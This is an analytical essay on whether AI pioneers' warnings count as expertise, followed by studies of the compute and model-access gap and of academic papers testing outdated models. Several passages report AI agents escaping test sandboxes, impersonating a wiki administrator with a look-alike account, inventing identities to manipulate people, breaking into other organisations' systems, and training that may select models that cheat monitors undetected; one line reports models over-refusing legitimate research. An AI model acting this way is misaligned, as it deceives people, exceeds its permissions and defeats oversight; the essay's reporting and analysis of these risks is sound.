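The first two rows, where Hinton knows most, are the same in every column. The answer still ranges from about 1% to 25%, only because of differences in the other two rows, where he has no special standing. The table is a simplification, since a machine capable of a serious attempt at control would also be harder to stop. People who multiply stages together often forget this and get too low a figure. But a virologist or a security engineer could change Hinton's estimate a lot without disputing anything he knows about neural networks.

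In a *Guardian* interview that 凤凰网 describes, Hinton replied to Huang that he was not predicting anything, but wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen. He said you would not get into a car if you were told it had a 10% chance of rolling over. His warning is more modest than a prediction, and he is better placed to make it, because a person can know enough about a technology to say that its danger isn't negligible without being able to put a figure on it. But his comparison still depends on a number, since people get into cars every day knowing that a crash is possible, and would not if the chance were one in ten.

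By Ballantyne's standard, Hinton trespasses if he offers 10% as an expert's estimate. He mostly doesn't if he offers it to mean "take this seriously" and admits that nobody can calculate it. Unfortunately, headlines include the figure without the admission, which is the harm that concerns DiPaolo.

### Bengio on cheating that nobody catches

In a blog post of 11 September, Bengio wrote that companies' attempts to correct misaligned AI (AI that pursues something other than what people intend) might be hiding the problem, because those attempts reward and select systems that cheat without getting caught. *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* (董静, 2026, in Chinese) reported the post.

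To see how this could happen, suppose a company has 1,000 versions of a model, of which 800 are honest, 150 cheat crudely and 50 cheat carefully. Its monitor catches 90% of the crude cheats and 10% of the careful ones, so the company finds 135 + 5 = 140 cheats and discards them. The remaining 860 versions include 15 crude cheats and 45 careful ones. When the company runs the monitor again, it catches about 18, or 2%, down from 14%. The true rate of cheating has also fallen, but only from 20% to 7%, and three quarters of the remaining cheats are careful, up from one quarter.

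In this example the fix helped. Real training could do worse than a simple filter, since a model that loses reward whenever it is caught may learn to cheat more carefully. It could also do better, if penalties for crude cheating make the model more honest in general. To find out, the company would need a second monitor not used in training, and an outsider would need to see the results.

Bengio has the relevant skills, because he has studied how training shapes a model's behaviour throughout his career. He lacks the companies' evidence, so he falls into the mildest of Ballantyne's categories, that of experts who have a field's skills but not all of its evidence. He also said "may", so he claimed only that the mechanism is plausible. Of the three men's statements, his is the closest to his own field.

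Bengio also defers more appropriately to researchers inside the companies. Two days before the post, he had said that scientists at frontier companies often notice risks months before the public can use a model, and that society should take their views very seriously. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed further incidents of models acting deceptively and said that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026). This supports Bengio's view that monitoring is inadequate, but it does not show whether the companies' fixes have been making models better at cheating.

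### LeCun on leaky sandboxes

A sandbox is a computing environment meant to stop a program from affecting anything outside it. LeCun told Forlini that the sandboxes in the 2026 incidents were "leaky and horribly designed", that the incidents were "totally preventable", and that many AI labs do not understand the basics of cybersecurity.

Like LeCun, Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI developer Cohere, blamed weak containment and saw no inner drive towards autonomy in the agents. Michael Jordan told Cerf that OpenAI had run "rather stupid experiments" in which it let agents do whatever they wanted and encouraged them. Forlini notes that even an OpenAI safety researcher named poor understanding of cybersecurity as a main reason why AI might do great harm. LeCun and the researcher agree about the labs' security, but LeCun is reassured because better engineers could fix it, while the researcher is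 frightened.

Few dispute the first part of LeCun's explanation, that containment failed. The second part, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", is much weaker. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, dislikes the word "rogue" as much as LeCun does, but he describes behaviour that is hard to reconcile with LeCun's claim. The OpenAI agents that took over a German wiki used it as a message board for solving their tasks. From 26 May some of them edited under the name of one of its administrators, and at one point they created an account with the same name except for a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "e". In separate tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, agents invented human identities and used them to manipulate people.

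A hole in a sandbox explains how an agent got out, but not why it then pretended to be an administrator. LeCun could answer that it did so to complete a task somebody had given it. But then "what they've been asked to do" covers almost anything an agent might do in pursuit of a goal. That is close to Hinton's worry, reported by Ma, that AI systems may derive harmful subgoals from the goals people give them. The two men agree more about why the agents acted as they did than their tone suggests, but they disagree about whether engineers can keep such systems contained as they become more capable.

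That question belongs largely to computer security, which is neither LeCun's field nor Hinton's. LeCun was also generalising from the handful of episodes of unexpected behaviour that had reached the news. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, reports that in late September OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of such episodes, and that Axios called the problem "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known".

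In Seoul, LeCun went further and said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets (박). Aircraft safety has its own specialists, who work from decades of accident records that AI doesn't have. LeCun may well be right that the sandboxes were terrible. But as a general account of the danger, his explanation goes beyond his evidence at least as far as Hinton's 10% estimate does, and he hedged it less than Hinton did.

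### Does anybody own the question?

The pioneers have a better defence than any of the three that Ballantyne considers. Pauling trespassed on medicine, which had its own experts and methods, but it is hard to say which field Hinton is trespassing on, because no established profession studies what happens to a society that builds machines cleverer than its members.

Noah Smith, an economics writer, makes a more general version of this objection to Ballantyne in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* He asks who decides where a field's borders lie. In practice, experts certify one another, and sometimes they are wrong about their own expertise. He cites string theorists who for years promised tests that never came, and calls such groups squatters. Outsiders can break up a false consensus, as the journalist Zeynep Tufekci did early in the Covid-19 pandemic when she challenged official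 advice on masks. If AI safety researchers or company staff claimed sole authority on AI risk, Smith would presumably call them squatters too.

He is right that outsiders are useful, but his best evidence concerns the novelty of their ideas, and novel ideas can still be bad. In one study he cites, roofers, carpenters and inline skaters considered why workers avoid uncomfortable safety gear, and each group came up with more novel solutions for the other groups' fields than for its own. Ballantyne doesn't object to outsiders investigating and suggesting things unless they are confident of their answers.

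Established fields study most parts of the question, so the claim that it belongs to no field also proves less than it seems to. Security engineers study containment, risk analysts study how to estimate rare disasters, economists study how fast firms adopt a technology and what a delay would cost, and political scientists study whether rival states cooperate. On *Newsnight*, Hinton predicted that countries would eventually work together to stop AI from replacing people, because their interests coincide, and wondered only whether they would do so in time. That is a claim about international relations, and arms control specialists know far more about it than he does. Levy makes a similar point about the pandemic, that someone who can assess claims about how viruses evolve will typically be unable to assess whether a lockdown does more good than harm. Bengio's proposal to license frontier AI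 raises the same difficulty.

None of these specialists is an expert on the whole question. A political scientist who dismisses the risk without knowing what current models can do is trespassing on machine learning. On the central question of how systems much cleverer than people would behave, nobody has the evidence that Ballantyne's definition of an expert requires. The defence is therefore partly right, because Hinton cannot trespass on a field that does not exist, but this also means that neither he nor LeCun can be an expert in it. Both are entitled to argue about it, and listeners should judge their arguments without giving much extra weight to their prizes.

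*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* (2023) reaches a similar view by looking at the three men's careers. Its author wrote it after a friend changed his mind about AI risk on hearing Hinton. The essay credits the three with persisting with neural networks from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, when little was working. But they had chosen the method because it resembled the brain, and the essay suggests that it succeeded because large networks can hold rich representations. A commenter replied that the brain may well work that way too. The essay also counts only one major paper by any of the three in the previous five years, so it treats them as experts on deep learning in general but not on the latest models. It says that forecasting AI risk has "no real experts" of the kind that physicists were for the atomic bomb. It concludes that the pioneers deserve more weight than most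 other sources, but that any one expert deserves less weight on AI risk than on most other subjects, so the friend should have changed his view, but by less than he did.

This seems about right for 2023, though a count of famous papers is a crude measure of what someone knows. It fits Bengio less well now. Ballantyne praises the philosopher Al Mele for learning enough neuroscience to assess neuroscientists' claims about free will. Bengio has done something similar by turning to safety research and founding an institute for it. Even Jordan, who calls Hinton's argument science fiction, told Cerf that Bengio was "a little different" because he works directly on safety.

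### Access does not explain the split

Inside knowledge has not settled how worried to be about AI, since the best-known pioneers who had it disagree. LeCun, who joined Facebook (now Meta) in 2013 to head its AI research, has spent longer inside a large company than Hinton or Bengio, and he is the least worried of the three. Hinton, who spent about a decade at Google, and Bengio, who made his career at universities, are both very worried.

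Other experts' views are just as mixed. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, gives a higher figure than the one Hinton called not unreasonable. Gomez, who runs a company that builds models, blames poor containment. Jordan, an academic like Bengio, thinks the whole debate has become science fiction.

These few famous people are not a representative sample, so access might still shift opinion on average. Access also varies, and what LeCun saw at Meta would not have shown him what OpenAI's agents were doing in 2026. But critics cannot dismiss Hinton and Bengio by claiming that anyone who had inside access would be less worried.

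Having access is also different from having the skill to use it. *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026) quotes an interview in which David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI, said, "I’m not a scientist. I’m a writer." He said his knowledge was of the conditions in which the company did its safety work, which he thought were still too much like a start-up's. This is valuable evidence about how the company operates, and he was careful not to present it as anything more.

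The pioneers' disagreement seems to come mostly from theory. LeCun holds that systems trained on text do not understand the physical world well enough to be dangerous in the way Hinton fears, and that progress will be too gradual for a sudden takeover. According to the 2023 essayist's reply to a commenter, Hinton's alarm began while he was designing a learning method closer to the brain's. He came to think that backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, would be better than anything modelled on the brain. He was still at Google then, but he could have reached this conclusion at a university.

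## Measurements of the gap in computing power and model access

Scientists can work on theory without a company's permission, but to find out what a particular frontier model does, they need either enough computing power to build a comparable one or access to the model. Universities no longer have that much computing power, and the companies decide who gets access.

### The compute divide

Companies have more computing power for AI research than universities do, a gap researchers call the compute divide. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry's share of the largest AI models had grown from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) reports that new AI PhDs were equally likely to choose a university or a company in 2011, but that nearly 70% went to companies by 2020.

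*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examines 650 notable models, meaning ones that were widely cited, historically important or the best of their time. Of the quarter that used the most computing power relative to other models of the same period, academic labs built about 65% in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams made up entirely of company staff built 81% of them.

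They also looked at whether academics' share of papers had fallen in subjects that need a lot of computing. They counted terms such as "GPU" (the type of chip that does most AI computing) and "large-scale" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers across 25 subfields. Between 2012 and 2021, a 10% rise in such terms went with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers by purely academic teams. In natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots, the fall was 2.43%. Counting words is a rough way to measure computing power. The fall may have happened because companies priced academics out of these subjects, or because they hired the academics who worked on them.

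All these figures predate the boom that followed ChatGPT, and the gap is now much wider. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing power at the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit, at the end of 2024 and about 1.7 million a year later. In 2024 the University of Texas at Austin announced that it would buy 600 H100s, which Stanford HAI considered enough to place it among the best-equipped universities in the world. OpenAI had about 670 times that much computing power at the end of 2024 and about 2,800 times as much a year later. Academics who have any such chips typically have one to eight.

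Professors mainly miss out on practical knowledge. Besiroglu and colleagues describe how hardware often fails while a company is training a large model, and dedicated engineers have to repair it. Someone who has only read about such work is poorly placed to predict how soon it will produce a stronger model. But researchers can test a model without building one, and academics have adapted by studying models that companies release. At NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, the number of papers on Google's BERT, a language model released in 2018, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021.

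### Is computing power the main constraint?

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 500 AI researchers in the United States in 2022, about two thirds of them academics. Asked what they would buy first if their budget doubled, 52% chose more staff and only about a fifth chose computing power. Respondents had abandoned projects for lack of data or people more often than for lack of computing power. Academics also reported using about as many hours of chip time on their most demanding projects as company researchers did, though an old chip does much less computation in an hour than a new one.

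This is compatible with the figures on the largest models, because the survey asked a broad group of people about their own work. A robotics professor, for example, may need a good programmer more than a thousand H100s. Respondents who already used a lot of computing power did say they needed more, and academics were more likely than company staff to say their needs had outgrown what they had access to. The survey also took place months before ChatGPT's release, and fewer than 2% of the roughly 31,000 people on the researchers' list replied. It is fair evidence that most AI research can be done without enormous computers, but Hinton and Bengio are giving evidence about frontier models, which are the exception.

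By Epoch AI's tentative estimates, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta probably used less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch suggests that the rest were probably used by smaller developers of language models, people running open-weight models, and other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose what appears on Instagram. These chips did not belong to universities. But cloud companies rent out some of this capacity, so a government that wanted to give its universities a substantial share could probably find the chips. It might have to act soon, because the largest companies' share could grow quickly. In Epoch's illustration, if the top two companies had 20% of the world's AI computing power and their computing power kept growing a third faster than the world total, they would have about 80% within five years.

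### Projects that academics dropped

More computing power would not let a university inspect a company's unreleased model, so access is a separate problem. Bucknall and Trager (2023) studied the effects of model access in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. They classified 66 AI safety papers by who wrote them and how those researchers accessed the model they studied, and also interviewed 12 researchers.

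| Team | Model built in-house | API | Open model | A mixture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 26 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 37 |
| University | 1 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 18 |
| Company and university together | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Independent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The totals overstate the companies' share of the field, because the search began with papers from five AI organisations and then added papers that cited them. The contrast between the first two rows is more informative. Most company teams studied a model their own organisation had built, while 15 of the 18 university teams relied entirely on an API or an open model. None of the 25 papers on interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal states, relied on an API alone.

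Seven of the 12 interviewees, all academics, said access often decided whether a project went ahead. One said their lab had "settled on other projects" to avoid the limits. Another wanted to study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour but had no practical way to fine-tune one, and the largest open models were too expensive and complicated to use instead. Interviewees most often mentioned research on "emergent" abilities, which appear only in the largest models, so academics cannot explain how they work by studying smaller ones.

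Academics can also draw wrong conclusions because they do not know what they are testing. In one published study that Bucknall and Trager describe, the author attributed a model's behaviour to its training on human feedback. Several credible sources later told the author that the model had received no such training, which made the explanation irrelevant.

Interviewees said that an ordinary API was enough for much of the work that measures what models do, though running enough trials could cost more than a university lab could afford. Some of the projects they dropped may now be possible with open-weight models such as DeepSeek, which Epoch AI judges to be not too far behind the best. But researchers who want to study abilities that only the strongest models have are no better off than in 2023.

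### Less disclosure and less time

Companies have also been publishing less about their models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 for how much they disclose about matters such as training data and computing power. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition used some new criteria and added companies, so part of the fall may come from changes in the index.

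Companies give the people they invite to test models before release more access than academics get, but often not much more. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to give these evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't define exactly what that means. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes three levels of access and matches them to terms in the code.

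| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable | Term in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capabilities | "State of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the result | "More innovative" |

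Evaluators also need time. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most models, but outside evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators can often find only the obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Companies have reasons to limit access. An outsider who sees the probabilities a model assigns to words can sometimes work out trade secrets such as the model's size. Supervising evaluators takes staff time, and a model may change so much in 20 days that the results no longer apply to the version that goes on sale.

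Some testers told Axios that by July 2026 they were getting days for testing, down from weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Several testers often had to share one connection with a cap on its use. The tests had also become more expensive. EquiStamp, a testing company, received a request for a harder cybersecurity test that would use unpublished software flaws, and its chief executive said that a single flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are also changing faster than the auditors' techniques.

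Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that companies give this access voluntarily and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side". Chan blamed the short testing periods and limited connections on this dependence. Evaluators who gain better access than professors can therefore lose some of the independence that makes professors' views valuable.

### How far public models trail internal ones

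Outsiders have to guess how far public models lag behind internal ones, because only the companies know what they have. *Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 post on an online forum of AI safety researchers, guesses that public models will probably trail the best internal ones by three to six months. In late June, the public could not buy access to the strongest internal models at any price. Earlier delays had been short enough, and the differences between models small enough, that outsiders lost little by waiting.

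The same delay puts outsiders further behind as progress speeds up. In one forecasting model, the best internal system in June 2028 makes software research 2.8 times as fast, and a system three months older makes it about twice as fast. By May 2029, those multiples are 1,700 and 84. The multiples and dates are speculative, but the pattern holds whenever progress is accelerating.

Measuring the gap in months of delay also understates it, because companies add restrictions to the models they sell. The author did not expect these restrictions to be much of an obstacle, but several researchers replied that they already were. One said that the restrictions on cybersecurity work had been a huge problem for their team's safety experiments, and another said that a new model often refused to help with ordinary strategy research.

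A claim that AI cannot yet do something may be true of every model on the market but false of one that a company has not released. Published papers are even further behind, since the models they cover are often old by the time the papers come out.

### What outsiders could discover about the break-ins

In August 2026, *Science* published *Who checks what AI can do?*, an editorial by the computer-security researcher Thorsten Holz. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed by then that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. Holz credited the companies with reporting the incidents, but wrote that outside the companies "there was no way to discover, reproduce, or verify what had happened".

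This claim is too strong for the best-known incident, in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face noticed and contained the intrusion itself, and reported it to the police and the public. OpenAI did not announce that its models were responsible until five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face staff reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They first tried commercial frontier models, whose safeguards blocked the attack code, and then used an open-weight model on their own machines. They worked out what the intruder had done and which passwords and other credentials it had taken, but they could not tell which model was behind it.

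Holz may have been thinking of scientists rather than victims, and no professor could read Hugging Face's security logs either. His claim also fits the Anthropic incidents much better. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two organisations Anthropic had been able to contact had noticed nothing. PyPI, a public software library, did catch part of the activity. Its automatic security systems removed a malicious program about an hour after Claude uploaded it, apparently without anyone at PyPI knowing where it came from.

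Anthropic had not noticed either. The earliest incidents were in April, so the evidence had been in its files for about three months before anyone looked. Irregular, an outside firm with far more access than any academic, supplied the test environment and also missed the open internet connection that made the break-ins possible. Meta blamed its own incident on a mistake by the same firm, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The company that Meta's model broke into was not named, so outsiders could not ask what it had noticed.

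These cases weaken the assumption that insiders know what their models have been doing. An Anthropic employee who said in June that Claude had never broken out of its tests would have been wrong, despite having better access than Hinton. But once the company looked, it found all three incidents within two days, which even an eminent outsider could not have done.

### Who gets deep access

A few organisations have access that most academics lack, including government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research, and contractors such as Irregular. Their access varies by model. Commenters on the forum post reported that OpenAI had let METR test GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards before release, and that Apollo had no access to a version of Anthropic's Fable without strict limits on AI research. The UK institute and Apollo had less than a week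 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so even government evaluators are not guaranteed enough time.

In September 2026 Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, both said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies. Hinton backed a letter setting out conditions for this, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). OpenAI then promised to let outside groups assess its models during training, but it named no partner and gave no terms, according to Constantin's *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (2026). The terms matter because evaluators can spend weeks inside a company and learn little, as Brookings warns in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). If the evaluators get good access and can publish their findings, scientists like Hinton will have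 better evidence to draw on, even if they never see the companies' logs themselves.

Ordinary academics can apply to programmes that mostly make the public product cheaper. OpenAI's researcher access programme subsidises use of its API, which helps researchers afford enough trials. OpenAI and Anthropic also let approved organisations do cybersecurity work that the normal safeguards would block. Governments offer computing power through schemes such as the US National AI Research Resource, which can help a researcher run an open-weight model but not obtain a closed one.

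### Company credits and independence

Free credits for using a company's system may influence what academics study. Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, looked for signs of this in 104,226 scientific papers from 2018 to 2025 that cited AI models. They used language models to analyze the acknowledgements and classify how each paper used AI. Papers that thanked a company for credits were 3.8 percentage points less likely to rely on an open-weight model than otherwise similar papers. About 82% of papers with no identified funding or company involvement relied on an open-weight model.

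A simple explanation is that credits work only on the company's own platform, whereas a donated chip can run any model the researcher can download. Papers that acknowledged donated hardware or time on a supercomputer were slightly more likely to use open-weight models. But the result for credits is fragile. Only 940 papers acknowledged credits, and researchers with credits also used larger models, which accounts for about half of the difference. Among the 61,689 papers with full information on the authors' countries, the difference shrank to 1.1 points and could have been due to chance.

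The study measured which models researchers chose, and did not test whether credits made researchers kinder to the companies. Credits probably do have that effect at least sometimes, given what Chan said about evaluators. A professor whose next project depends on renewed credits has some reason to avoid offending the company, and should disclose the credits when testifying about its models, as Gowers disclosed his free use of OpenAI's.

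The larger change in these papers is that academics work with company researchers less often. In computer science, the share of papers with at least one company author fell from 19.2% in 2018–2022 to 9.1% in 2023–2025. Over the same periods, the use of models available only through a company's API rose in every group of countries that Trišović and Sivaloganathan compared. Working with company staff had given some academics a way to learn how these systems are made, which paid API access does not provide.

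## Audits of the models that academic papers test

Scientists who cannot examine a company's internal models can still read published tests of the public ones, but most of these papers cover models well behind the best that anyone could buy at the time. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how far behind they are.

The auditors searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly work, for papers on language models dated between January 2022 and April 2026, and found 112,303 records. They used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, and kept the 18,574 papers in which researchers tested a named model on a practical task in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding.

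They compared the models using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score per model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. A paper's gap is the score of the best publicly available model when the researchers ran their tests, minus the score of the best model they tested. The median gap was 10.45 points, and it grew by 4.07 points with each year of publication. About one paper in six had no gap.

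### Old models, weak versions and unreported settings

Gringras and Salahshoor divide the problem into three parts. The first is temporal lag, meaning that the researchers tested an old model. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was still the most common main model in papers from the first quarter of 2026.

The second is tier lag, where researchers test a weaker version of a model although the same company already sells a stronger one of about the same age. An example is testing GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o is available. Among the 4,014 papers where the comparison was possible, the weaker version trailed the stronger one by a median of 12.63 points. That figure is shaky because most of these papers pair GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, whose recorded release dates are exactly 90 days apart, the most that the audit's rules allow. OpenAI dates GPT-4 one day earlier, and with that date the median falls to 8.54.

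The third is unreported settings. Many recent models can reason through a problem before answering, search the web or run code, but only if the user switches these features on. Only 21.2% of the full texts on models that could reason reported whether the researchers had switched reasoning on. For tools such as web search, the figure was 5.6%. If such a model fails, the reader cannot tell whether better settings would have helped it succeed. The gap in points doesn't reflect this problem, because the index uses each model's best score under any settings, so even a paper on the best model available can understate what that model can do.

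### Converting points to months

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. At that pace, a gap of 10.45 points equals about nine months of progress (10.45 ÷ 14 = 0.75 years). This conversion is rough because many of the papers predate September 2024. Models without reasoning had been improving by only about 6 points a year, a pace at which the same gap would equal 21 months.

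Some gaps between the model tested and the best model exist because researchers picked a weaker model, not an older one. In about one paper in ten, the researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo when the best model was GPT-4, although the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in the audit's records is three months newer than GPT-4.

The gap can grow even if researchers don't become slower. A researcher who always stayed nine months behind would have been 4.5 points behind at the old pace of progress and 10.5 points behind at the new one.

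The largest uncertainty is when the tests took place. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave a date, so for the other papers Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that researchers had run the tests 180 days before publication. They also tried other assumptions, and the answer changed a lot:

| Assumed date of the tests | Median gap in points | At 14 points a year | At 6 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of publication | 14.84 | 13 months | 30 months |
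| 180 days before (main estimate) | 10.45 | 9 months | 21 months |
| 365 days before | 3.83 | 3 months | 8 months |
| Date stated in the paper (746 papers only) | 3.52 | 3 months | 7 months |

The 746 papers that state dates are not typical of the collection. Medical researchers gave a date far more often than coding researchers did, and researchers who report dates may also choose their models more carefully. But the gap in these papers is close to what the whole collection would show if tests usually took place a year before publication. If so, researchers start with fairly current models, and much of the ageing happens while they write up and wait for peer review.

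That would be kinder to the researchers, but it wouldn't help the reader. The first row shows roughly how far a typical paper's model trails when the paper comes out, regardless of when the tests took place. At the recent pace, that is about a year. All these figures also compare papers with public models only, and the companies' internal models are further ahead.

### Publication delay

Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, counted the days between a model's release and the appearance of a paper about it. In 40 papers and reports from the year to July 2026, the newest model was a median of 281 days old. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 days for preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review. But in three of the preprints, all posted on the same day in July 2026, the newest models were between 455 and 722 days old. Iacono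 chose the 40 papers and reports by hand and coded them alone, so the medians may not hold for other papers.

A much larger study found the same problem getting worse in medicine. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 records from PubMed, a database of medical research. The average time between the release of the newest model a paper named and the paper's publication rose from about 4 months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026. Faster progress at the frontier cannot inflate this delay, which is measured in months, the way it inflates a gap measured in points.

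The most rigorous medical studies tested some of the oldest models. In randomised trials, which assign people by chance to use the AI or not, the median model was 21 months old at publication, compared with 3 months in preprints. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this more to the choice of model than to the slowness of trials. They note that 62% of the trials used a model family that its developer had stopped updating, and that trials of families still in development were no further behind than other studies.

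The comparison that leaves out discontinued models supports this argument less than it seems to, because it also leaves out many of the slowest trials. A trial that starts with a current model and takes two years may well finish with a discontinued one. Only 22 trials remained in the comparison. But Bin Tareaf and colleagues sensibly suggest designing trials so that researchers can replace the model partway through.

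Scientists move on from old models faster than they used to. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) examined 108,514 papers that cited any of 62 models, and counted those that used a model to produce their results. Use peaked about four years after release for models released in 2019, and about 18 months after release for those released in 2023. With each later year of release, models reached their peak 27% sooner, and the period in which their use stayed above half the peak was 23% shorter. The data end in 2025, too early to show whether recent models will stay in use for long, but the trend held when Trišović included only models that had been out for longer.

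Scientists can switch to newer models faster and still fall further behind the frontier. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an Epoch AI estimate that the frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026. If the gap widened by 4.07 points a year, the models in academic papers improved by about 8.4 points a year, two thirds as fast as the frontier.

### Papers that may name the wrong model

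A result about an old model can still be true of that model, but some researchers may not have tested the model they named. Some academics buy access from unofficial resellers because OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell API access in China and several other countries, and official prices are high elsewhere.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 of these resellers in the code behind 187 papers. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of those papers. The researchers began with papers from two leading AI conferences in 2024, where 92 projects had code that called a language model through an API. Of those projects, 21 used a reseller.

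They then tested 24 models sold by three of the resellers, using a "fingerprint" method that identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions. Eleven of the 24 failed. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. A researcher who relied on a reseller could have wrongly concluded that the model was dangerously bad at medicine.

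Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the experiments in the 187 papers, so their work doesn't show how many of those results are wrong. Fingerprints can also mislead, and the other 14 services may be better or worse. Still, readers can't spot the problem from a paper that gives only the model's name. Researchers who use a reseller should say so and, if they can, check a sample of the answers against the official service.

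### From one model to "AI"

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that in 52.5% of abstracts, researchers drew conclusions about AI or language models in general, although they had tested particular ones. Software flagged only about 42% of abstracts, but it missed about a quarter of the cases that people had identified in a sample, so the pair raised their estimate to correct for this. General conclusions have become more common.

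They give a hypothetical example of the harm this can do. Researchers test GPT-4o mini on medical cases, with reasoning and web search turned off, and write in their abstract that language models fail at diagnosis. A journalist shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who reads the headline has no reason to suspect that the study tested a small, cheap model without those features.

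The mistake can be large in coding. OpenAI's figures, collected by Iacono, give GPT-4o 33.2% and GPT-5 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. OpenAI ran the two tests differently, so the model alone may not explain the whole difference. But months after GPT-5 went on sale, researchers still wrote about GPT-4o more than any other model, and anyone who took its score as the score of "AI" would have badly underestimated what programmers could already buy.

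Researchers who test ten leading models and find the same fault in all of them have some basis for a claim about language models as a group. Gringras and Salahshoor count that claim in the same way as one based on a single weak model, so their 52.5% figure includes general claims that may be justified. Their strictest measure counts papers that tested a model at least 12 points behind, reported settings incompletely, and drew a general conclusion without any comparison with people. In the fields where they expected such a comparison, 8.9% of papers met all of these criteria.

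### Which findings outlast the model

Critics of outside academics can use these audits to make the serious charge that a professor who learns about AI from journals will tend to underestimate what current systems can do, and may pass the mistake on to a legislature. The models tested were roughly a year behind when the papers came out, the papers often leave out the settings, and the abstracts present the results as facts about AI in general.

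The criticism is fair for anyone who relies on journals alone, but the audits do not show how many experts do. Gringras and Salahshoor studied papers, not their readers, and a professor can try the newest public model for the price of a subscription. The audits also covered applied fields, so their figures do not show how old the models are in the safety research that Hinton and Bengio draw on.

There is no good evidence that sceptics choose weak models to make AI look bad. Papers with negative conclusions were not measurably further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones. But the same delay weakens a negative conclusion more, because new models can often do what an old one could not.

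The academics' best reply is that a finding can remain true long after the model has gone out of use. Gringras and Salahshoor agree that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They did not rerun any experiments, so they cannot say how many conclusions a better model would overturn. Iacono suggests judging each claim separately, and sorts claims by how quickly they are likely to go out of date. The examples here are simplified:

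| Kind of claim | Example | How fast it ages | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What current AI can do | Language models cannot pass this exam | Fast, since one new release can overturn it | Whether the newest models still fail |
| How a product behaves | A chatbot refuses a third of medical questions | Fast, whenever the company changes the product | Whether the filters, tools and settings are the same |
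| Patterns of error | Rewording a question changes the answer | Varies, since a pattern can persist while scores improve | Whether the typical failures still occur |
| Effects on people and institutions | Students trust a confident wrong answer | Usually slower | Whether the effect depends on how good the model is |

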